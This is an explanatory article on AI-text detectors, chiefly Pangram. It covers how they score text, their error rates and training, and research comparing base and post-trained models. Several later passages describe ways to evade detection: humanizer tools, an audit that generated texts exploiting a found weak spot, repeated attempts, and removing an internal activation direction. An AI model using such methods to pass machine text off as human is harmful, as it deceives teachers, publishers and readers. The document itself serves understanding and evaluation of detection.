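# Can language models write prose that passes as human, and what do AI-text detectors such as Pangram measure?

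## What AI-text detectors do and what "undetectable" means

An AI-text detector classifies a piece of writing as the work of a person or a language model. Teachers use detectors to check essays, publishers use them to check manuscripts, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web or the press is machine-written. The best-known detector in 2026 is Pangram, from a company that Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded in 2023, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). GPTZero, Originality.ai and Turnitin sell competing tools.

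A detector normally receives only the text, with no record of the typing, so it can't work unless machine wording differs from human wording in some regular way. Such a difference would come from how developers build language models.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that", for which the model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Always choosing the most likely token produces dull, repetitive prose. Drawing without any restriction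 produces an odd token every few words, because the vocabulary contains so many of them. Most systems therefore use a setting called temperature, which raises or lowers the chance of drawing the likely tokens.

The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and papers, have it predict the next token at each position, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. It continues a forum post as a forum post and a legal contract as a legal contract. It makes a poor assistant because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question.

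Post-training turns the base model into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant. People wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked different answers to the same request, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and further training pushed the assistant towards answers that the second model scored highly. About 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the judgements. All this took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, yet it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. It may also have made the model's output more uniform, since *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on preferences reduced the variety of a model's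 output compared with its base model. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) points out that much of the research on detectors tests text from post-trained models, so the detectors could be picking up the habits of assistants more than those of language models in general.

### Kinds of detector

One family of detectors runs a language model in reverse, so to speak. Instead of drawing tokens, the model scores the tokens that are already on the page. The usual measure is perplexity:

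$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the scoring model gave to each token, given the ones before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token had a one in ten chance, and 2 if every token had a one in two chance. Low perplexity means the wording is predictable, which counts as a sign of machine writing. DetectGPT makes slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies (*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, 2026). Binoculars uses two models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. The choice of scoring model matters a lot. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two versions of Binoculars built on different models and found that only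 one was good enough to use.

Perplexity is an imperfect test for machine writing because a language model's training data also has low perplexity for that model, and most of that data is human writing. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch makes this point in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). It may explain a result the science blogger Janelle Shane got in late 2022, when she gave a detector a passage from a book published in 2019 and it reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it.

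Trained classifiers such as Pangram and Originality.ai learn to separate human from AI text using many labelled examples, without being told what to look for. The research group Epoch AI says GPTZero instead relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, while *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* groups GPTZero with Pangram as a trained classifier. The second description is probably current, since it cites a 2026 paper on the tool. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in mathematical writing, says Pangram has a reputation among researchers as the most accurate detector available.

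Another way to check a text is to ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote it. For years this was unreliable. A professor at Texas A&M gave students zeroes because ChatGPT said it had written their papers, although a chatbot has no record of what it has produced for other people. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs tested successive models on 100 passages, half of them human. GPT-4 got 52% right, no better than chance. GPT-4.1 reached 71% in 2025, and by early 2026 the leading models were above 90%. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 85% when n8programs showed it four labelled examples of each kind, so the older models' main limitation seems to have been too little exposure to AI prose, rather than a lack of ability.

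The newest models do better still. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on some 36,000 documents with a plain request for a judgement. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was also competitive, and it cost $27 per thousand documents, against $376 at Pangram's standard price. General models can also give reasons for a verdict, which Pangram does not. Both studies have ties to Pangram. The company paid for n8programs' use of the models, and its co-founder Emi co-wrote the larger study. But the finding that a cheap general model can match Pangram's product goes against the company's commercial interest.

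Watermarking is a separate technique that needs the developer's cooperation, because the developer uses a secret key to steer the model's random word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that this key cannot identify text from another company's model.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors calculate a score first and turn it into a label afterwards. Say the score runs from 0 (surely human) to 1 (surely AI). The threshold is the score above which the detector calls a text AI. Suppose someone scores 100 human texts and 100 AI texts and tries two thresholds. The numbers here are invented:

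| Threshold | Human texts labelled human | Human texts labelled AI | AI texts labelled AI | AI texts labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 4 | 97 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 88 | 12 |

The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector labels AI, which is 4% at the lower threshold and 1% at the higher. The false negative rate is the share of AI texts that it fails to label AI, which is 3% at the lower threshold and 12% at the higher. Only the threshold differs between the two rows; the detector is the same. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Lowering both rates at once requires a detector that is better at distinguishing human text from AI text.

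A single "accuracy" figure hides this choice, so researchers often fix one error rate and report the other. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sets the threshold for its open detectors so that 1% of human texts are flagged. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that detector users decide how many errors of one kind they can tolerate before comparing tools. When false positives were capped at one in 200 human texts, Pangram was the only one of their four detectors that met the cap without losing accuracy.

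### Five things that "undetectable" leaves open

A claim that an AI text or model is undetectable is incomplete unless it specifies the judge, the judge's version, the threshold, the length and genre of the text, and the number of attempts the writer may make.

AI text can be judged by a classifier, an experienced reader or another language model, and they make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that one open classifier caught about one in 200 of the AI texts in languages other than English. Nearly all AI prose in those languages is therefore undetectable to that tool, but we can learn very little about the prose from this. Human judges vary too. In a study that n8programs cites, five expert readers mistook human writing for AI text 5.6% of the time on average, but never did so when they pooled their verdicts.

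Whether a text is detectable depends most clearly on the detector's version, and a text that passed in March 2026 could fail in June without being changed. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) used 100 abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and counterparts written by several language models. In March, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of that model's abstracts fully human and classified every real abstract correctly. This was decent evidence at the time that GPT-5.4 could write undetectable abstracts. By May, Pangram had released version 3.3.2, which was significantly more accurate on GPT-5.4 abstracts. Epoch AI then tested version 3.3.2 on a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the detector caught all 99 passages that came from a plain request.

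The threshold can do the same on a smaller scale. Epoch AI also had models imitate particular authors after seeing samples of their prose. Pangram sometimes labels a text "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. It missed 10.1% of the imitations if "Mixed" counts as a miss, and 6.1% if it counts as a catch.

Genre made a larger difference in the same test. Pangram missed 1% of the imitations in fiction and 25% in scientific writing. Spero told NPR that Pangram is more likely to err when it has little text to evaluate. Jabarian and Imas found error rates near zero even for passages of 50 words or fewer, but a June 2026 audit by the online publication Indicator found that slight changes to short passages could reverse a verdict. Pangram may therefore be reliable on short texts that nobody has altered.

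Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting a text past a detector. If the detector misses a share *p* of a model's texts, and each new text is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of *n* texts gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat the patterns that the detector caught the first time, so 65% is likely too high for someone who tries again without changing their approach. Someone who learns from the verdicts may do much better. Indicator's reporter first looked for a weak spot in Pangram and then created 588 texts to exploit it, of which 86% passed as human.

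A claim that specifies all five sounds less impressive but is more useful. In June 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote scientific passages of about 500 words imitating a given author. On a single attempt, 48% of them did not get an unqualified "AI" verdict from Pangram 3.3.2 at its default setting. For fiction by the same model, the figure was 3%.

### From distrust to routine use

In 2023 there was a strong case against detectors. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca et al., 2023) tested 14 tools on 54 documents that the researchers had written or generated themselves. The most accurate tool, Turnitin, scored 76%. Most errors came from labelling AI text as human. On average, the tools correctly identified 94% of the plain human texts, about two thirds of the unedited ChatGPT texts, and only 15% of the ChatGPT texts that had been through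 a paraphrasing program. One tool, Content at Scale, was right about all 18 documents of human origin but none of the 36 from ChatGPT. The researchers fairly concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable", though their sample was small and they did not test Pangram.

Many people still hold that view of detectors in general. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, complains that objections to detection usually rest on information one or two years old or on tools that publishers don't use. Her *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) describes a UK publisher, reportedly part of Penguin Random House, that ran a novel through Pangram and raised suspicions with the author's agent. The author provided 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the agent dropped the author anyway. Large publishers now put clauses about AI into book contracts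 and rely on Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its website and iPhone app, so anyone can scan a post or comment for an estimate of how much of it a machine wrote. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that the scan works only on texts of more than 100 words published after July 21, and that writers can check their own drafts and remove scans they believe are mistaken. Writers can also turn detection off for their posts. Substack told 404 Media that the feature does not penalise AI-assisted writing or affect how readers discover posts. Some writers still called the feature a witch hunt, a comparison the Authors Guild had made in May about detectors in general.

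Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text has become more credible. In May 2026, when critics accused the author of a prize-winning story in the magazine Granta of using AI, Granta asked Claude whether the story was AI-written and was widely mocked for it. The author was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think Granta's method was sound but a few months early. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, is more cautious than the book publishers about acting on a verdict. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some of them could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings, as long as a suspicion leads to a rejection and never to a public accusation.

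## How Pangram turns a text into a verdict

Pangram is a neural network trained on labelled examples, so what it responds to depends heavily on how the company chose those examples. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) described how they assembled the training data for an early version. They credited the data and the training method for most of that version's advantage over other detectors. The network has changed a lot since then, but the company still describes the same basic method of assembling the data.

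### Training on pairs of texts

Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that hardly any could contain chatbot-written text. More than half were reviews of businesses and products. The rest included 7 million book samples, 3 million scientific papers and only 23,000 pieces of student writing. They set aside 4 million documents for testing.

The classifier also needs AI texts. Simply asking a language model for a few million documents would leave the topics and lengths up to the model. A classifier could then do well on this data by learning which topics chatbots tend to write about, but it would fail when a person wrote about one of them.

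A synthetic mirror is an AI text on the same topic as a particular human text and of about the same length. Take a three-star restaurant review. Both texts here are invented, and they are shorter than real training examples:

> **Human:** Went on a Tuesday and the place was dead. Chowder was good, bit salty. Waiter forgot our bread twice, then brought us free pie, so we're even. Don't try to park.

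> **Mirror:** Harbor Grill has a lovely waterfront setting and a welcoming atmosphere. The seafood was fresh, but the service was slow and prices were a little high. A decent choice overall.

To produce the mirror, Pangram asks a language model for a review with the same star rating, restaurant name and word count as the human one. The classifier can't use these shared features to tell the two texts apart, so it has to use other differences, such as the clipped sentences in the human review and the balanced generalities in the model's. The human reviewer also mentions the free pie because it happened, while the model had no visit to report. A classifier trained on such pairs may therefore pick up on concrete detail as well as style.

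For a student essay, Emi and Spero had a model suggest a title and then write an essay of the same length with that title. Sometimes they had the model continue the opening of the human text instead, which makes the mirror closer in style to the original and the pair harder to tell apart. The model might copy passages from the original, which would then be human text labeled as AI, so Pangram filters them out. Emi and Spero also removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay about", since otherwise the classifier would learn to rely almost entirely on them.

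### Searching for difficult examples

Simply adding more pairs stopped improving accuracy at around 40,000 examples per genre. Accuracy stayed below 98% even with 100,000 per genre, about a million in total. An accuracy of 98% would still mean a wrong verdict on one document in 50, as Aerts (2026) notes in *How does Pangram work?*, the company's own plain-language guide. Most of the extra examples were too easy. A neural network learns by correcting its errors, so an example that it already classifies correctly and confidently changes almost nothing.

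Emi and Spero's solution was hard-negative mining. A "negative" in this context is a human text, and a "hard" one is a human text that the classifier wrongly labels AI. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a first classifier on 360,000 examples from nine genres.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect the ones it labels AI.
3. Pick up to 10,000 of these per genre at random, generate a mirror for each, and add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set.
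4. Train a new classifier on the larger set, and repeat from step 2 until the results stop improving.

The mirrors in step 3 keep the classifier from learning that a whole type of text is human. Suppose the first classifier mistakenly flags many formulaic hotel reviews written by humans. If Emi and Spero had added only those reviews to the training data, the next classifier might have learned that formulaic hotel reviews are always human and missed the AI ones. With a mirror next to each review, it has to learn subtler differences between human and AI reviews. The procedure also avoids the expense of generating tens of millions of mirrors that wouldn't improve the classifier.

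On human texts that the classifier had not trained on, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. In a pool of 24 million documents, that would reduce false alarms from about 550,000 to about 5,000. The largest improvements included Wikipedia articles, where the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. But these test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so the result mainly shows that the classifier works on texts similar to those it trained on. Email was a better test because Emi and Spero had excluded it from training. Their report gives two different false positive rates for email after mining, 0.00% and 0.8%. The higher rate would still be decent for an unfamiliar genre, but it is 40 times the overall rate.

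The procedure searches for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, but not for AI texts that it misses. This fits the company's priorities. In *Pangram 3.1*, the documentation for a version released in January 2026, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) say they weighted the training and adjusted the scores to make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative.

### Inside Pangram 4

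Pangram 4, released on July 29, 2026, is built on an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published its internal numbers, or weights. Pangram has not named the model or given its size, according to Utomo's article *Pangram 4* (2026), which draws on Pangram's documentation for this version. Utomo works for eesel, which sells an AI blog writer and runs the tool's drafts through Pangram.

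Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, so Pangram trains small adapters instead, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a correction made from two much smaller tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, the correction has 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. Pangram trained the model this way in two stages, merging the first adapter into the model before training the second. The whole job took four days on eight graphics processors.

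Like language models that generate text, the underlying model processes text from left to right, so at each word it can use only what came before. In a single pass, it would have to label the first sentence of a passage without using the rest. Pangram 4 therefore repeats the input, so that every word in the second copy has the full passage before it.

Four "heads" then turn the model's internal representation of the text into probabilities. A head is a small final layer trained to answer one question:

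- The segment head sorts a whole stretch of text into one of 15 levels of AI involvement.
- The token head gives every single token a probability of being human, AI-assisted or AI-generated.
- The mixed-authorship head estimates whether the stretch contains text of more than one kind.
- The humanizer head estimates whether somebody ran the text through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors will label it human.

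The AI-assisted class exists because Pangram has also trained on human texts that commercial models edited, as well as on mirrors, since version 3.0.

The humanizer head does not affect the verdict, and its training does not change the rest of the network. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), a second article from eesel, explains that Pangram isolated the head's training because letting it affect the underlying model concentrated false positives in academic writing and essays by second-language writers, even though the overall false positive rate stayed the same.

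### From tokens to passages

Suppose a student hands in a 900-word essay (about 1,200 tokens). The student wrote most of it, but a chatbot wrote two paragraphs in the middle (tokens 361 to 600) and polished the conclusion (tokens 1,081 to 1,200). The numbers in this example are invented, except for the limits and formulas Pangram has published.

Pangram 4 works on windows of 512 tokens, so it divides the essay into overlapping pieces, say tokens 1 to 512, 345 to 856 and 689 to 1,200. Token 450 is in one of the chatbot's paragraphs and falls in the first two windows. In the first window, which cuts the paragraph off partway, the token head gives token 450 a 70% probability of being AI-generated. In the second, which contains the whole paragraph, it gives 90%. Pangram averages the two and gets 80%.

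Labelling each token by its most likely class would give a messy result, with single words switching from AI to human and back in the middle of a sentence. Real documents rarely look like that. Pangram 4 therefore uses a conditional random field, a statistical model that judges the whole sequence of labels at once. In its simplest form, it gives each possible sequence of labels *y* a score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i s_i(y_i) + \sum_i t(y_{i-1}, y_i)$$

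The first sum measures how well each label fits the evidence for its token. The second makes a change of label from one token to the next more costly than staying with the same label. Take three neighbouring tokens with AI probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and ignore the AI-assisted class. Judged one at a time, they come out as AI, human, AI, which has a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486. Calling all three AI gives only 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324. But if every change of label cuts the result to a tenth, the first sequence changes twice and drops to 0.005, so the second wins. (The formula adds where this example multiplies, because it works with logarithms.)

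Pangram's version combines the evidence from the segment, token and mixed-authorship heads over the whole document. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, finds the best sequence without trying every one. Pangram then moves the boundaries to the ends of sentences and requires each passage to be at least about two sentences long. Version 3.1 could locate a change of author only to within about 75 words.

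A token's label depends on its surroundings, so the same paragraph can get different labels in different documents. Utomo quotes a teacher who scanned part of a student's work and found it almost entirely human. When the teacher rescanned most of that part with some new paragraphs, the score was 99.9%, and some paragraphs had changed from green to red. Pangram lists this as a known limitation. Scanning the whole document once avoids the contradictions, but the teacher still wouldn't know which earlier result was right.

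### Reading the result

Suppose Pangram labels every part of the student's essay correctly. It then reports the essay as 70% human, 10% AI-assisted and 20% AI-generated. These percentages are shares of the text, measured in characters. They are not probabilities, so "20% AI-generated" does not mean there is a one in five chance that the student cheated.

Pangram then labels the whole document "Human" if at least 90% of its characters are human-written, "AI" if at least 80% are AI-generated, and "Mixed" otherwise. The student's essay is Mixed. If the chatbot had only polished the last 90 words, the essay would have been exactly 90% human and labeled Human. An essay that a chatbot polished from beginning to end would be Mixed, since it would be neither 90% human nor 80% AI-generated.

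Software that connects to Pangram also gets an assistance score for each passage:

$$\text{assistance score} = P(\text{AI-generated}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{AI-assisted})$$

Say the student's polished conclusion has a 25% probability of being human, 60% of being AI-assisted and 15% of being AI-generated. Its score is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45. A passage with a 55% probability of being human and 45% of being AI-generated also scores 0.45. The same score can therefore describe a text that is probably human but edited by a model, or one that could be either human or AI-generated. The score measures the estimated amount of AI involvement, so it is a mistake to read it as the chance that the text is AI.

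*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for the May 2026 version, bases the label directly on the score: up to 0.25 is human, 0.25 to 0.5 is lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderately AI-assisted, and above 0.75 is AI. In Pangram 4, the label comes from the decoding step, and the score is a separate output.

Pangram also gives each passage a confidence level of High, Medium or Low, which reflects how strongly the conditional random field favours one labelling over the alternatives. The company warns that this level is "not a calibrated probability estimate". With a calibrated estimate, about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence would be correct. Pangram does not promise a similar rate for "High", and a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong verdict, especially for a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

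### Minimum length and languages

Pangram 4 needs at least 50 words, down from 75 in version 3.1. Aerts explains the minimum by describing a map on which texts in similar styles lie close together, with human texts in some regions and AI texts in others. Each additional word makes a new text's position more precise, so a short message could belong almost anywhere.

Pangram intends its detector for prose in complete sentences. It warns of more errors on short conversational replies, source code, reference lists, instructions, technical manuals, templated writing and text full of mathematics. Much of this writing leaves the writer few choices, so there is less style to judge.

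Version 4 officially supports 24 languages, two more than version 3.1. The company reports that it misses 0.28% of AI texts in Czech, 0.34% in English, 0.89% in Spanish, 1.78% in French, 3.17% in Persian and 5.32% in Urdu. The company's false positive rates are low in every language, with a maximum of 0.036% in Ukrainian. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an outside study, tested Pangram 4 on a benchmark of non-English AI texts and found that it missed 29% of them. The languages and the models that wrote the texts may explain some of the gap, but the company's multilingual figures look optimistic to me as a guide to unfamiliar material.

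### What the headline figures measure

In the abstract of their report, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, give three figures in one sentence: a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. The two eesel articles trace the error rates to these tests:

| Figure | Value | Texts tested |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, English | 0.0041% | 1,000,000 human texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages (41 errors) |
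| False positives, 104 languages | 0.0014% | 996,273 human texts from FineWeb2 (14 errors) |
| False negatives, English | 0.3396% | 519,993 texts by 26 AI models (1,766 errors) |
| False negatives, 18 languages | 1.24% | 190,149 AI texts |
| AUROC | 0.9916 | "Pangram's own corpus", with no test set named |

Utomo's article lists 23,578 errors for the fourth row, which would be an error rate of 12.4%. That can't be right if the highest rate for any single language was 5.32%, so the count probably has an extra digit.

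The company's scoring was strict in that it counted a verdict of Mixed as an error for texts that were entirely human or entirely AI. Version 3.3.2 missed 1.99% of the same English AI texts, so version 4 is an improvement. But by the company's own measurements, Pangram 4 did worse than Pangram 3 in every category of DetectRL, a public benchmark.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every AI text above every human text has an AUROC of 1. Unlike the error rates, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

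The three headline figures cannot all describe one score on one set of texts. Use the share of AI-generated text as the score. A human text with the correct label has a share of at most 10%, and an AI text with the correct label has a share of at least 80%. Whenever both labels in a random pair are correct, the AI text therefore has the higher score. The probability of that is

$$(1 - 0.003396) \times (1 - 0.000041) \approx 0.9966$$

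so the AUROC on those texts would have to be at least 0.9966. The published figure is lower. It implies that about one pair in 119 is in the wrong order, when the error rates allow at most one in 290. The AUROC must come from other, probably harder, texts or from a different score. There is nothing improper about that, but readers of the abstract will naturally assume that the figures belong together.

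The false positive rate also applies only to ordinary web pages in English, and rates for other genres can be much higher. Masrour and colleagues found that Pangram 3.3 had no false positives among 1,058 speeches, but a rate of 0.49% for poetry. The company also gives two different rates. Pangram's launch announcement (2026) for version 4 still advertises one false positive in 10,000 texts, while 0.0041% is about one in 24,000. An outside test on older web pages found 2 false positives in 20,100, which is too few to distinguish between the two rates.

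The headline figures are for version 4. Desai and colleagues used a later version, 4.1, in November 2026. They list no release date for it, and its error rates may differ.

### How this differs from perplexity scoring

A perplexity detector tends to mistake a language model's training data for machine writing, especially famous documents. The Declaration of Independence appears many times in training data, so a model more or less memorises it. If the model gives each word of the text a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is extremely low. The detector treats this as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Less famous writing can also be misclassified if it follows a strict convention, because conventional wording is predictable too.

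Emi and Spero's second objection was that companies like OpenAI don't give outsiders full access to the probabilities inside their best models. A perplexity detector therefore has to use a different and often weaker model, whose predictions may be a poor guide to what the better one would write. This problem grew as the models improved.

Pangram's training works against the first mistake. Training labels depend on who wrote the text, however predictable it is, and if the classifier flags a well-known human document, hard-negative mining can add it to the next training set. But Pangram 4 is built on a language model that was probably also trained on the Declaration of Independence, and some trace of that familiarity could affect the verdict. Aerts's claim that a model's familiarity with a historical document "could never" cause a false positive is therefore too strong.

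Kharisma believes that Pangram measures how predictable a text is, because rewriting eesel's drafts in a different style did not change their scores. This is a guess based on one company's drafts. Pangram says that its detector uses no hand-picked features and does not calculate perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model.

*Seeing in Pangram Space* (2026) describes how the company looked inside the network to see where the distinction between human and AI text appears. The company trained a very simple classifier on the activity of one layer at a time, using 400 texts for training and 100 for testing. After the second layer, the classifier was already right 83% of the time. The company compares this to detectors that only count words, which also do reasonably well. By layer 24 the accuracy was 100%, though on only 100 texts. The texts also formed clusters according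 to which AI model had written them, which surprised the researchers.

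## The style that post-training leaves and detectors pick up

A verdict of "AI-generated" is a claim about a text's origin, but Pangram can't observe that origin directly and has only learned how its AI examples differ from its human ones. The AI examples appear to come almost entirely from assistants, because making a synthetic mirror means asking a model to write something, and base models don't reliably follow requests. Each example from an assistant differs from human writing in two ways: a machine wrote it, and developers had trained that machine to be helpful. A classifier could learn to recognise either difference and do equally well on its training data.

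Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can show whether a detector responds to machine origin or to something that post-training adds. The two models share the same design, vocabulary and pre-training, and both write by sampling one token after another. A detector that responds to machine origin should therefore flag both about equally often, while one that responds to the effects of post-training should flag the assistant but not the base model.

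### The same model before and after post-training

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* made this comparison in May 2026 with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, small models whose developers have published both the base and the assistant version. The researchers took 256 human passages and 256 AI passages, including news stories, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia articles, and kept only the first sentence of each. Each model continued every sentence once, and the detectors received only the continuations.

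With human openings, the two versions of Llama-3-8B got these average probabilities of being human:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Assistant | 17.1% | 30.3% |

Qwen3-8B showed a similar gap. The gap between base model and assistant was about as large when the opening sentence was AI-written, so the human opening can't be the main reason the base model's prose looked human. Continuations of human sentences did score slightly more human than continuations of AI-written ones.

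The researchers also trained the assistants further on ordinary web text, using only next-token prediction and no detector. This restored much of the lost human-likeness, and the detector verdicts changed even though a machine wrote the text both before and after the extra training. The researchers built a rewriting tool on the same principle.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison from the same month. The researchers collected 500 human texts, 100 each from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT. Base models and assistants wrote continuations from the openings of these texts, and the researchers kept only those within 20% of the length of the human original. They also removed base-model text that had broken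 down into gibberish, since a detector might classify it as human.

Of the seven detectors Anand and colleagues tested, Pangram and GPTZero were the most accurate at telling assistants from people, and they also showed the largest gaps between assistants and base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. A detector can evidently be good at catching assistants without being good at catching language models in general.

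The two kinds of model, however, got slightly different tasks. A base model received the opening as plain text to continue, while an assistant received a request to write about the topic and begin with the given words. The request itself could have brought out the assistant's style, so Anand and colleagues also gave three assistants the same plain text as their base models. Detection was still higher for the assistants, by 90 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. Post-training therefore matters even without a request, but the task format accounts for some of the difference, and perhaps much of it for Qwen.

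A second complication is that base models write worse. In paired comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the assistant's text to the base model's about 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. Detectors may therefore classify base-model text as human partly because it is clumsy. Filtering out the worst texts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Differences that don't depend on a detector

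If the only evidence for an assistant style were that detectors flag assistants, the argument would be circular. Anand and colleagues therefore also measured how much each text overlaps word for word with a huge collection of public writing from before 2023. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words that starts there and also appears in the collection. The overlap density is the average length of these runs:

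$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

Here *N* is the number of words and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest matching run that starts at word *i*, so text full of familiar phrases has a higher density. Suppose the longest matches in the collection for the invented sentence "The dog chased a philosophical tractor" are "the dog chased a" and "a philosophical". The runs starting at the six words have lengths 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the density is 13/6, or about 2.2.

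| Genre | Human | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In every genre, the assistants' wording overlaps least with earlier human writing. This fits their reputation for stock phrases, because an assistant can constantly repeat phrases that were uncommon in human writing before 2023.

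The base models are closer to the assistants than to the humans in all five genres, although Pangram groups them with the humans. Part of the human lead may be an artefact, because the collection includes some sources of the human test texts, such as Reddit stories and an essay website. Still, base-model text probably differs from human text in ways that Pangram makes little use of.

Models' grammar also differs from people's. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared both grammar and vocabulary, and Carnegie Mellon University summarises its results in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*. The models used present participial clauses, as in "The mayor left early, avoiding reporters", at two to five times the human rate. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o used passives that leave out who did something,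 such as "mistakes were made", half as often as people did. The differences were largest for models trained to follow instructions, which tended towards a dense, noun-heavy style that limited their ability to imitate other kinds of writing.

### Removing the difference inside the model

These comparisons show that post-training and the detectable style occur together. Anand and colleagues looked inside the assistants for something that produces the style.

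A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. The researchers recorded these lists while base models and assistants were writing, and averaged them for each model. The difference between the two averages is a direction that describes how the assistant's internal state typically departs from the base model's.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for the base model and (6, 5) for the assistant. The averages differ only in the first number, so removing the direction would mean setting that number to zero for every token the assistant writes and leaving the second alone. In a real model the direction combines thousands of numbers, but it can be removed in the same way, without retraining. Detectors should then flag less of the assistant's text if the direction helps produce the assistant style, while their verdicts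 should stay the same if it only accompanies that style.

Pangram flagged more than 95% of the texts from each of the 11 assistants before the direction was removed. Removing it lowered the rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of them, including Gemma-2-9B, which went from 100% to 2%. (The paper's text gives the number as eight, but its results table lists seven.) The rate fell by 36 points for Mistral-7B, by 10 for the smallest Qwen model, and by only about 6 for Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

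Removing any direction from a model's internal state might confuse a detector, so the researchers tried removing five random directions in each of four models. None of these lowered Pangram's rate by more than 1.6 points, whereas removing the direction between base model and assistant lowered it by 70 to 99 points in the same models. The researchers had used Pangram to choose among candidate directions, which somewhat inflates the Pangram result. They did not use GPTZero to choose, and its rate still fell by 44 to 72 points.

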